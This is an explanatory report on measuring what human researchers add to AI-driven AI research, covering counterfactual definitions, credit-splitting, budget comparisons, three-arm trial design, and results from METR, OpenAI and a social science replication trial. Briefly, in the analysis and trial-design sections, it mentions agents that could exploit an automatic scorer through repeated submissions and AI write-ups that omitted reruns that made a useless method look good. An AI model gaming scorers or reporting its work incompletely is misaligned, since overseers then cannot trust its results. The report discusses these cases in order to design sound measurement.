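# Measuring What Human Researchers Still Add to AI-Driven Research

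## Why measure what human researchers still add

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of building AI systems, improving them and making them safe. For most of the field's history, people carried out every step. AI companies now give a growing share of the work to their own models, usually as agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task, writes and runs code, reads the output and continues without a person directing each step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls this AI R&D automation, a term that covers anything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do the whole job. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with no human intervention. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026)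 that it had not reached that point yet.

Before that point, people and AI systems work side by side, and researchers disagree about how much the people still matter. The human contribution to a piece of research is the output that would be lost if the human work in question were absent and the AI were still in place. This quantity is counterfactual because it compares what happened with something nobody observed.

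### Who does what, stage by stage

A research pipeline involves choosing a question, designing experiments, writing code, running jobs, analysing the output and checking the result. The division of work between humans and AI varies considerably across these stages.

People still control the choice of research questions more than any other part of research. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Part of the reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and works well where a computer can check success automatically, as in coding and mathematics. For a new research direction, such a check is either unavailable or very slow.

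METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this weak side in its November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result fits the division that AISI describes, but how much it shows depends on how often the same reviewers would judge human designs useful.

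AI does better once someone has clearly defined the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents to work on the open question of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, iterated, and outperformed human researchers. Chan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. So AI can generate and rank ideas for a defined problem, but it is still mostly people who define the problem.

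Delegation to AI has gone furthest in coding. Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and Claude writes over 80% of the company's production code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found that where progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they do significantly worse where the task calls for strategic judgment.

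Agents also run the experiments they have coded and repair the infrastructure those experiments run on. Fortune (2026), citing a company blog post, reported that by mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. But in March, Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI helps keep the largest training runs working properly, a task that involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

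In analysis, AI systems draw the plots and spot patterns across runs, but their conclusions may not be reliable. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and neither came close. Both models reran near-identical training runs, and luck made a useless method look better. One write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and the other left them out. The researchers had to check every result themselves, and describing the project as "done by AI" would omit that work.

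A few systems cover the whole research process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which creates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, and writes and reviews the manuscript. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so this is stronger evidence that the system can complete the whole process than that it produces good research.

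### Inside the conversation: OpenAI's study of scientists

Company-wide figures like these do not show how a person and a model split a single task. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) gives a closer view of academic science. It analyses more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists in seven fields, from biology to physics, sent to ChatGPT. To protect privacy, the team did not read the messages and used software to sort them by research activity. The team also surveyed 251 of the participants.

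Reading and writing account for 28% and 27% of the average scientist's messages. About 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026) reports that the scientist brought a specific question in about 35% of these messages, asked for improvements to an existing idea in about 36%, and asked ChatGPT to propose the question in about 23%. Roughly seven in ten therefore started from a human's question or idea.

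The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision of the output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request demanded greater expertise. The other two thirds may also have needed human work, since the chat doesn't show when a scientist corrects a paragraph in a word processor or throws it away.

The survey respondents estimated that they work about 1.9 times as fast with AI at equal quality, and that without it coding would take nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long. About 45% also said that time spent checking and correcting answers limits AI's value. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study's reception, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the productivity figures because people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. The participants had all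 signed up for a free ChatGPT plan, and all three of the study's authors have ties to OpenAI. These problems affect the message counts less than the self-estimates, though the counts also describe keen users.

The 1.9 figure, even if accurate, measures AI uplift, meaning how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. It doesn't measure what people contribute. A scientist could work twice as fast with ChatGPT even if ChatGPT would produce nothing without the scientist. Liao notes that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas survive into the final papers, a gap that bears more directly on the human contribution.

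### Why counting code or hours does not work

Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes telling an agent which of three experiments to run, and the other two would have produced nothing useful. The agent then works for six hours, writes 5,000 lines of code and returns a useful result. The human share is zero by lines of code and just under 3% by hours. Both figures are the same whether the agent would have picked that experiment anyway, so that nothing would be lost without the ten minutes, or would have picked one of the other two, so that the entire result would be lost.

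Shares of the work can also mislead because they add up to 100%, while the losses from removing each contributor need not. If a result needs both the researcher's choice and the agent's code, removing either one loses the whole result, so each is responsible for all of it. If either the researcher or the agent could have produced the result alone, removing one loses nothing. So if AI does 80% of the coding, it does not follow that people account for 20% of the result.

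Hours have also become harder to count. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes any measure based on time per task less reliable.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US database of occupations and their tasks, divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI's staff rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. These detailed ratings show which tasks still involve people, but not whether a person's approval is a formality or keeps the project from going wrong.

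### Who needs the answer

AI companies need this measurement for their safety rules, some of which tighten once AI speeds up research by enough. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's own later estimate was also about two, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,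 2026). That interval is too wide to show whether a company's speed-up is just under or just over a factor of two.

For governments, the issue is speed. AISI warns that if AI takes over more of the research, capabilities that help with cyberattacks or biological misuse may arrive before anyone has tested safeguards against them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes where experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far this takeover can go, and what new evidence could help settle the question. Chan and colleagues list decisions that depend on such evidence: what companies should have to report, where to set regulatory thresholds, and whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI R&D.

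Research managers have to decide whom to hire and whom to let go, and figures for time saved are a poor guide to those decisions. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. They put most of that time back into research, and they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and heavy demands on their time to verify AI output. A manager who saw only the seven hours might cut staff just as the need for people to test hypotheses and check AI output was rising. With fewer researchers, a company also has fewer people who understand its systems well enough to notice when an agent has made a mistake, which output figures don't show.

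Finally, forecasters want to know how close AI is to doing AI research by itself, but they mostly extrapolate trends in other quantities. Epoch AI names two favourites, which are the growth of computing power and the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Both are easy to measure, but neither covers a job such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

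### A small experiment, and the terms it needs

A laboratory that wants to know what its researchers add could run an experiment on forty modest research questions, such as "does removing duplicate documents from the training data lower this small model's error rate?" An AI agent would answer twenty of the questions alone (the AI-only arm). On the other twenty, the same agent would work with a researcher, who could spend up to an hour steering and checking it (the mixed arm). A reviewer who does not know which arm an answer came from would mark it sound or unsound.

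The laboratory assigns questions to the two arms by lot. With this random assignment, only chance can make one arm's questions easier than the other's. Suppose the mixed arm gets 16 of 20 right and the AI-only arm gets 11 of 20. The difference is 25 percentage points, but with so few questions, luck could have produced much of it. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Here it runs from about −3 to +53 points, so the researchers may have added nothing or may have made the difference on about half the questions. With 80 questions in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 39 points, and it would no longer be reasonable to conclude that the researchers added nothing.

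If the researchers, rather than a lottery, chose which questions the agent handled alone, they would probably give it the ones they expected it to manage. The agent might then get 16 of 20 easy questions right and the mixed teams 16 of 20 hard ones, so the figures would show no benefit from the researchers' help. Difficulty would be a confound, meaning something other than the human help that differs between the arms and affects the result. Real data have the same problem. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers some 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to the summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used AI most where it already performed well and not on the problems they called hardest. In METR's trials of AI uplift, developers held some tasks back because they expected AI to speed those tasks up.

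OpenAI had what it needed for a proper comparison. The plan whose members Liao and colleagues studied drew more than 13,000 first-wave applications, for up to 65,000 places, and OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced that a lottery would fill the first 10,000. Comparing the later work of winners and losers would show what free access adds, although losers who paid for ChatGPT themselves would blur the difference somewhat. The published study covers only enrolled scientists, so it has no comparison group.

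A lottery of that kind would still measure AI uplift, so researchers have to choose which quantity they want before they choose a design. A manager considering one more hire needs the marginal contribution, which is the change in output from a little more or less human work at current staffing. A government asking whether a company could carry on without its researchers needs the loss from removing all of them, and only some designs can estimate that. Once there is a result, the AI-only arm has to be checked for unrecorded human work. The AI Scientist, for example, starts from code templates that people wrote in one of its two modes. It also matters who reports the result and what they allow others to see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence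 they had found most informative.

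## Deciding which quantity to estimate

Suppose an AI company wants a cheaper way to train a small language model, and a panel scores every attempt from 0 to 100. The company's researchers could attempt the project without AI, its agents could attempt it without people, or both could work on it together. Write the score as Y(h, a), where h is 1 if people take part and 0 if they do not, and a is 1 or 0 in the same way for AI. With some invented scores, the four cases are:

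| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without people | Y(0,0) = 0 | Y(0,1) = 55 |
| With people | Y(1,0) = 40 | Y(1,1) = 70 |

On a real project the company sees only one of these scores, usually Y(1,1), and has to estimate whichever others its question requires.

Researchers need to describe each case precisely before measuring it. For mixed teams, Chan and colleagues recommend specifying in advance what people may do, such as reviewing the AI's output, redirecting it or taking over part of the task. A better score for the mixed team is evidence that human oversight improves the work if people mainly review, but not if people and agents work side by side without interacting. In the AI-only case, the agents must be free to take over the tasks that people did. Otherwise a company rule could make Y(0,1) equal 0, because an agent that had finished everything else would still be waiting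 for an approval that nobody is there to give.

### AI uplift and the loss from removing people

AI uplift is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), or 70 − 40 = 30 points. The human contribution, which is the loss from removing people, is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), or 70 − 55 = 15 points.

The uplift from AI doesn't determine the loss from removing people. With scores of 40 for people alone and 70 for people and AI together, the uplift is 30 whatever the agents score alone, but the loss depends on that score. If the agents score 0 alone, removing the people loses all 70 points. If they score 70, removing the people loses nothing, and if they score 80, it gains 10 points.

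Ajeya Cotra (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, makes the same point about farming. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because the machines would sit idle.

Cotra defines three milestones for AI that can be expressed in terms of the four cases. AI reaches "adequacy" when Y(0,1) first rises above zero. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. Both losses are measured from Y(1,1), so this means that Y(0,1) exceeds Y(1,0). It reaches "supremacy" when Y(0,1) exceeds Y(1,1), so that output rises when people leave. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, because a human who teams up with a chess program can at best defer to it on every move. The invented project is past parity but short of supremacy. Cotra thought that AI research as a whole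 had probably not reached even adequacy, but was not sure, partly because no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could only just manage it.

People can still contribute a great deal to a project that has reached parity. If people alone score 10, AI alone scores 20 and both together score 100, the project is past parity, yet removing the people would lose 80 points. The AI Futures Project uses a similar comparison to define its "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company past that point could still have excellent reasons to keep its engineers.

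"Full automation" can also describe research to which people still contribute. Cotra uses the term for the point at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. The invented project would lose 15 of its 70 points, or 21%, without them. A company with that loss across all its research would count as fully automated, even though its people were still responsible for about a fifth of its output.

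Real experiments show uplift and removal loss pulling apart. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe one in which participants saw an AI's prediction and then made their own decision. The interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI were the same for each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both | AI uplift | Loss from removing people |
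|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | 17 points |

The AI helped people more with the reviews, the task where people made the result worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are less accurate than the AI are also bad at deciding when to trust it. Across the studies they reviewed, when the AI was better alone, adding people lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. Over 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person, and most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Research seldom looks like that, so the human contribution to research may not be negative, but these results are a reason not to assume that it is at least zero.

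Most studies of people working with AI can't detect such a case. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer review by the same team, covers 1,955 comparisons between people using generative AI and people working alone. Only 171 of them include a score for the AI alone, so the rest can be used to calculate uplift but not removal loss. In those 171, the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a stricter test than comparing it with the AI alone, which is how removal loss is measured. If people alone score 60, AI alone scores 40 and the two together score 55, the combination falls 5 points short of people alone, but removing the people would still lose 15 points.

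### Dividing the credit

The uplift of 30 points and the removal loss of 15 add up to 45, but the team scored 70. Either side could have produced the remaining 25 points alone. Anyone who wants shares that add up to the whole needs a rule for dividing this overlap.

The most common rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each participant's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. People add 40 if they join first and 15 if they join after the AI, for an average of 27.5. The AI adds 55 if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, for an average of 42.5. The shares sum to 70, and with two participants the rule splits the overlap equally.

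*What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026), which applies the Shapley value to the components of AI agents, lists the four conditions that define it. The shares must add up to the total. Interchangeable participants must get equal shares, and a participant who adds nothing to any combination must get nothing. A participant's share for two projects combined must equal the sum of their shares for each. Only the Shapley value meets all four. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes these conditions as axioms of fairness, and the Shapley value suits questions about fairness, such as how to divide a bonus pool between a research group and the team that built its agents.

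This measure is a poor guide to how far the score would fall if somebody left. When people and AI score 70 together, people get 35 points if each side could also score 70 alone, even though the score wouldn't fall at all without them. They get the same 35 if each side scores zero alone, in which case removing them would lose all 70 points. In the running example, a manager who expected the score to fall by 27.5 without researchers would overestimate the drop by 12.5 points.

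The Shapley split also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the work. Suppose a project needs its researchers, its engineers and its AI, and scores 0 if any of them is missing. The people get half the credit if the analyst counts them as one participant, and two thirds if the analyst counts researchers and engineers separately. The split also depends on the score assigned when neither people nor AI take part. If half of the hotel reviews are fake, tossing a coin gets 50% right, so the analyst could set that score at 50 instead of 0. The people in that experiment get a share of half a point if it is 50 and 25.5 points if it is 0. Their share is positive in both cases, even though they lowered the AI's accuracy.

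Averaging the orders equally is a choice, and *What Is a Skill Worth?* discusses values that weight them differently. In most companies, the people were there before the AI. Using only that order gives people 40 points and the AI 30, so people appear to have contributed more, the opposite of what the equal average suggests.

### Removing everyone, or one more hour

A company rarely chooses between keeping all of its researchers and keeping none, so it usually needs to estimate the marginal contribution of one more person or one more hour of work. That contribution can be zero even when having some researchers is essential.

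Suppose the agents on a different project misread the goal and spend all their effort improving a measure that doesn't matter. Without human help, they score 0. A researcher who spends one hour correcting the goal raises the score to 60, three more hours of advice raise it to 70, and another four hours change nothing. The marginal contribution of the eighth hour is zero, but removing all eight hours would lose all 70 points. The same can be true of researchers. If each of four researchers would have noticed the mistake, the company could lose any one of them without harm, but not all four.

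Extrapolating from a single hour can also overestimate the researcher's total contribution. Suppose the researcher spends eight hours auditing a dataset, and the audit is useless unless complete. Removing any one hour loses the full benefit of 15 points. Multiplying that loss by eight gives 120 points, but removing the researcher altogether loses only 15.

Spending figures are misleading for a related reason. A company that spends sensibly keeps adding staff or computing until the last dollar brings in about a dollar of value, so the marginal value per dollar is similar for everything it buys, even though the total value can be very different. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, works this out using the elasticity of value (V) with respect to spending (E), which is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%, or (dV/dE) × (E/V). At the best level of spending,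 dV/dE is 1, so the elasticity is E/V, and a low elasticity means a lot of value per dollar.

For example, a company might spend $2 million on agents with an elasticity of 0.2 and $8 million on people with an elasticity of 0.8. The agents and the people would then each be worth $10 million, so people would account for 80% of the spending but half of the value. Cunningham thinks agents do have the lower elasticity, because they tend either to do a task cheaply or to be unable to do it at any price. The calculation assumes that the value of people and the value of agents add up, which in the running example would make the mixed team's score 95 rather than 70. It therefore leaves out the overlap that makes the human contribution hard to measure. Production functions, which are formulas for output in terms of several inputs, can allow for that overlap.

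The loss from removing people also depends on how long they are away. Cotra guessed that if teams of agents replaced everyone doing AI research and engineering, the agents would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. If that is right, an experiment that removed people for two days might find almost no loss. That result would be accurate for a two-day absence but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to do without people for a year.

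### Comparing at the same budget

The human contribution of 15 points assumes that spending on AI stays the same when people are removed. But removing people also saves money, which the company could spend on more AI. Suppose the researchers work on the project for eight hours at $150 an hour, for a total of $1,200, and that spending another $1,200 on agent runs would raise the AI's score without people from 55 to 62. At an equal budget, people then add 70 − 62 = 8 points.

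Both figures are correct. A government that wants to know what happens if the researchers walk out needs the figure of 15, and a manager deciding where to spend the next $1,200 needs the figure of 8. The two figures can also have opposite signs. If the extra runs raised the AI's score to 75, the researchers would still improve on the original agents' result, but the company would do better to spend their pay on computing.

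A split of credit can also account for costs. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) computes Shapley values after subtracting what each agent costs to run, on the grounds that an expensive contributor shouldn't get full credit for quality alone. If each point on the invented project is worth $100, the eight hours of human work cost $1,200, or 12 points. Subtracting that cost lowers people's share from 27.5 points to 15.5, ignoring the AI's own costs.

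In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) describes each agent and each person with a curve showing how score changes with spending. An agent's raw score is good enough if its curve is nearly flat beyond some reasonable amount of spending, but if the curve is still rising, any comparison has to include the budget.

Another July note (METR, 2026) quantifies such curves by estimating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then let agents spend more than $10,000 on the same problem and estimated horizons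 between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

On this problem, the best agents were therefore better value than a researcher at a budget equal to a day of the researcher's pay, but not at a budget equal to a month's pay. Running an agent again wouldn't produce the same gain twice. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run finds most of them. The estimates of human effort are rough because they are based on two interviews and an AI judge's ratings of past contributions. The experiments that the agents ran made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only the price of the model's tokens would make the agents look several times cheaper than they were.

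METR compared people alone with agents alone, so its curves have no counterpart to Y(1,1), where people and agents work together. METR says an experiment on people with and without AI would be very informative but is difficult to organise. Without that experiment, the horizon shows whether the company should choose people or agents if it can have only one.

A "budget" can also mean computing time or money. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and human experts choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, with a fixed coding agent to carry the experiments out. Everyone got the same 40 hours on one GPU, but an attempt cost an average of $282 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and $9,123 for an expert. Equal spending might favour the model even more, but probably not in proportion to the difference in cost. When the researchers made the older Opus 5.0 think much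 longer between experiments, its total cost rose by 53% and its compute efficiency by 38%, though the uncertainty range for the efficiency gain included no improvement.

### Speed, quality and errors caught

All of these calculations need an outcome, and the choice of outcome can determine whether the human contribution is positive or negative. Suppose the agents in the running example finish in 10 hours and the mixed team takes 20. People then add 15 points of quality and 10 hours of delay. The AI alone gets 5.5 points per hour and the mixed team gets 3.5, so the human contribution is positive for quality but negative for points per hour. The appropriate outcome depends on whether the company will use the result once or build on it for years.

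Jaffe and Sherburn got very different trends from the same set of runs. Their main measure is how much less computing a model needs to reach a given score than the best human attempt did. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much, and the figure for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their other measure is the final score, regardless of how quickly the model got there. It has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The trends may differ because scores usually rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better series of experiments can reach the expert's final score much sooner. A forecast of when human experts stop being useful would depend heavily on which measure it extrapolated.

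Neither measure gives the human contribution. The experts could not use AI to choose experiments or interpret results, so for this stage the study tested people alone and AI alone, but no mixed team. An expert working with Opus 5.5 might have done better than either alone.

The comparison between AI and human researchers depends on the stage of research as much as on the measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from about 50%, which is chance, to 70%. So AI looks better than experts at choosing experiments for a given problem and worse at judging proposals. But the proposals test rewards agreement with people, so a model with better judgment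 than theirs would score lower for disagreeing with them. TasteVal is the fairer test because it scores the results of the chosen experiments.

When oversight is measured by counting the errors that people catch, the count also has to be counterfactual. If a reviewer catches ten errors and an automatic check would have caught eight of them, the reviewer's contribution is two. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who made the strongest attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An automatic rule that requires every result to be repeated might capture much of this human advantage.

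### Averages and rare results

Most experiments report an average, which can hide everything that people add. Imagine two companies, each with 100 projects, and measure the value of each project in thousands of dollars:

| | Value of the 100 projects | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, AI alone | 100 worth 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Company A, with people | 98 worth 48, 2 worth 148 | 50 | 148 | 48 |
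| Company B, AI alone | 98 worth 52, 2 worth −48 | 50 | 52 | −48 |
| Company B, with people | 100 worth 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At company A, researchers spend some time on unusual ideas, which makes most projects slightly worse but turns two into breakthroughs. At company B, researchers check everything, which also makes most projects slightly worse but prevents two major failures. In both companies, the human contribution to the average project's value is exactly zero. But if company A wants one training method for its next model, it will take the best of its 100 projects, and people raise the value of that one from 50 to 148. The average is equally irrelevant to company B if one bad failure could ruin it.

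The evidence that people are still better than AI models at producing breakthroughs is weaker than it may seem. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the AI models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most people combined existing methods, as the better AI runs did, and 8% changed a method's structure. Forty hours of computing on a narrow task is probably too little for anyone to produce a breakthrough, so the test can't show whether people or AI models would produce more of them.

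Other methods can also miss rare breakthroughs. METR chose the NanoGPT contest partly because progress there comes in small, regular steps, and it warns that returns are much harder to estimate, for both people and agents, where progress depends on occasional breakthroughs after months of work. Small samples add to the problem. If people at company A produce a breakthrough on 2% of projects, a trial with 20 mixed-team projects has about a two-in-three chance of including none, and would then show only that people make the work slightly worse.

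## Comparing human-only, AI-only and mixed teams

A three-arm trial directly measures three of the four cases: people without AI, AI without people, and both together. Researchers can therefore calculate both the AI uplift and the loss from removing people without combining an uplift from one study with an AI score from another that used different tasks, models and graders.

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed such trials for AI R&D as the second of their fourteen metrics. They ask for each arm's absolute score as well as the gaps between arms, and suggest that almost any existing AI R&D benchmark could supply the tasks. If the tasks cover both safety and capabilities research, the results could also show which kind AI is closer to taking over. The expensive parts are recruiting experts and designing rules for how they work with the AI. Where a human baseline already exists, adding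 an AI-only arm costs very little, which may explain why comparisons between people and AI are common and mixed arms are rare.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of the proposal's limits. Benchmark tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as ambiguous goals and coordination between projects. The gap between the arms also depends on how skilled the people are and which tasks they get. Long, ambiguous problems favour mixed teams, while well-defined problems that split into parallel parts favour AI alone, so a company could largely determine its result through its choice of tasks.

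### Running the trial

The laboratory should list the work it wants done and draw tasks from that list at random, before anyone knows which kind of team will get them. A fixed list, which METR has tried in a pilot, stops people from holding back the tasks they most want AI for. The tasks should have no published solution, because a published one may be in a model's training data.

Each task should go to all three arms, with different people in the human-only and mixed arms so that nobody solves it twice. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks and 10 points between attempts at the same task. If each arm gets its own set of 20 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two arms is about ±14 points. If all arms share the same 20 tasks, differences in difficulty cancel out and the margin falls to about ±6, provided people help about equally on every task.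 Getting the same margin with separate sets would require 100 tasks per arm.

The participants should resemble the people whose contribution is being measured. A company that wants to know what its senior researchers add will learn little from a trial with graduate students. The organisers should grade everyone's research skill before the trial, for example with a short test project, and then randomly assign people to arms within each grade. They should grade experience with AI agents separately, since a good researcher who has never supervised one may spend the first day learning how. Training everyone beforehand reduces this problem but makes the mixed arm less typical of laboratories that don't provide training.

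The rules for working together can change the measured human contribution as much as the choice of people. Suppose an agent scores 55 alone, 58 with a person who may only accept or reject its final result, and 70 with a person who may redirect it along the way. The human contribution is 3 points under the first set of rules and 15 under the second. A laboratory deciding whether to keep a final sign-off needs the first figure. If it wants to know what it would lose without its researchers, it should test rules close to its current practice. A laboratory with the resources for a fourth arm can test both sets of rules. The mixed team should be free to submit the agent's work unchanged, because otherwise a low mixed score might only show that the rules forced people to interfere.

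Setting the same deadline for every team doesn't ensure that they work for the same amount of time, because agents sometimes stop early. On *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven machine learning tasks, most agents typically worked until the deadline, but OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 used only about half its time. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents stopped after spending less than half of their API budget. The operators of another benchmark manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. This lets the agent use its full time but adds human involvement to an AI-only run. An automatic message with the same wording in every run would let the agent continue without that involvement.

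Each time budget needs its own runs, because an agent's score two hours into an eight-hour run may differ from its score when it has only two hours. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested an agent under several time limits with almost identical prompts and found that its score at the same point in time varied significantly with the total time it expected to have. The agent apparently explores more when it has longer, and people probably do the same.

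All arms should also get the same computing power for experiments. The laboratory should record wages and the cost of running the models separately, so that others can recalculate the result for equal spending.

Graders should not know which arm produced a result. For written work, someone should first remove formatting and phrases that reveal AI use, and the graders should guess the arm after scoring. If there are three arms of equal size and they guess right much more than a third of the time, they weren't blind. Automatic scoring doesn't depend on blinding, but an agent can submit hundreds of attempts and learn to exploit the scorer. Every arm therefore needs the same limit on submissions and a final test on data that nobody could submit against.

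### A randomised trial on checking published research

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) describes a large social science trial close to this design. The trial randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team received a published article with its data and code and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find coding errors, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up). At each event, two of the articles contained errors that the organisers had found earlier and kept secret.

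The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article or look at the data or code. They uploaded the files, wrote the prompts, and ran ChatGPT's code on their own computers when it could not run an analysis itself.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
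|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

ChatGPT did not help people reproduce results. After adjusting for differences such as team size, the event and the members' seniority, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT changed the success rate by −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −14 to +11. The trial could hardly have found a large benefit, because the human-only teams already succeeded 94% of the time. It also doesn't show that teams with and without ChatGPT did equally well. An equivalence test checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and these data would have failed one with a margin of five points.

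Access to ChatGPT made teams worse at finding major errors, the ones that could affect an article's conclusions. After adjustment, teams with access found about one fewer major error each (interval 0.3 to 1.7). In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams said that AI had sped up their work, but on average they took slightly longer to reproduce results than people without it. No arm was good at finding errors, and teams across the trial missed about 85% of those the organisers knew of.

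Removing people, measured as the gap between the AI-assisted and AI-led teams, lowered the rate of reproducing results by 54 percentage points, far too large a difference to be chance. For major errors, the gap was 0.51 before adjustment and about 0.32 after, and the adjusted figure is compatible with no difference. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that people were needed to get the analysis to run, but much weaker evidence that they added anything to ChatGPT's ability to find serious errors.

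Even the 54-point gap does not exactly measure the human contribution, because people also took part in the AI-led arm. They chose the prompts and could help with technical problems, which probably narrowed the gap. But they worked with the AI through a chat window, and an agent with direct access to the files and software might have done much better without them. Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what AI could do.

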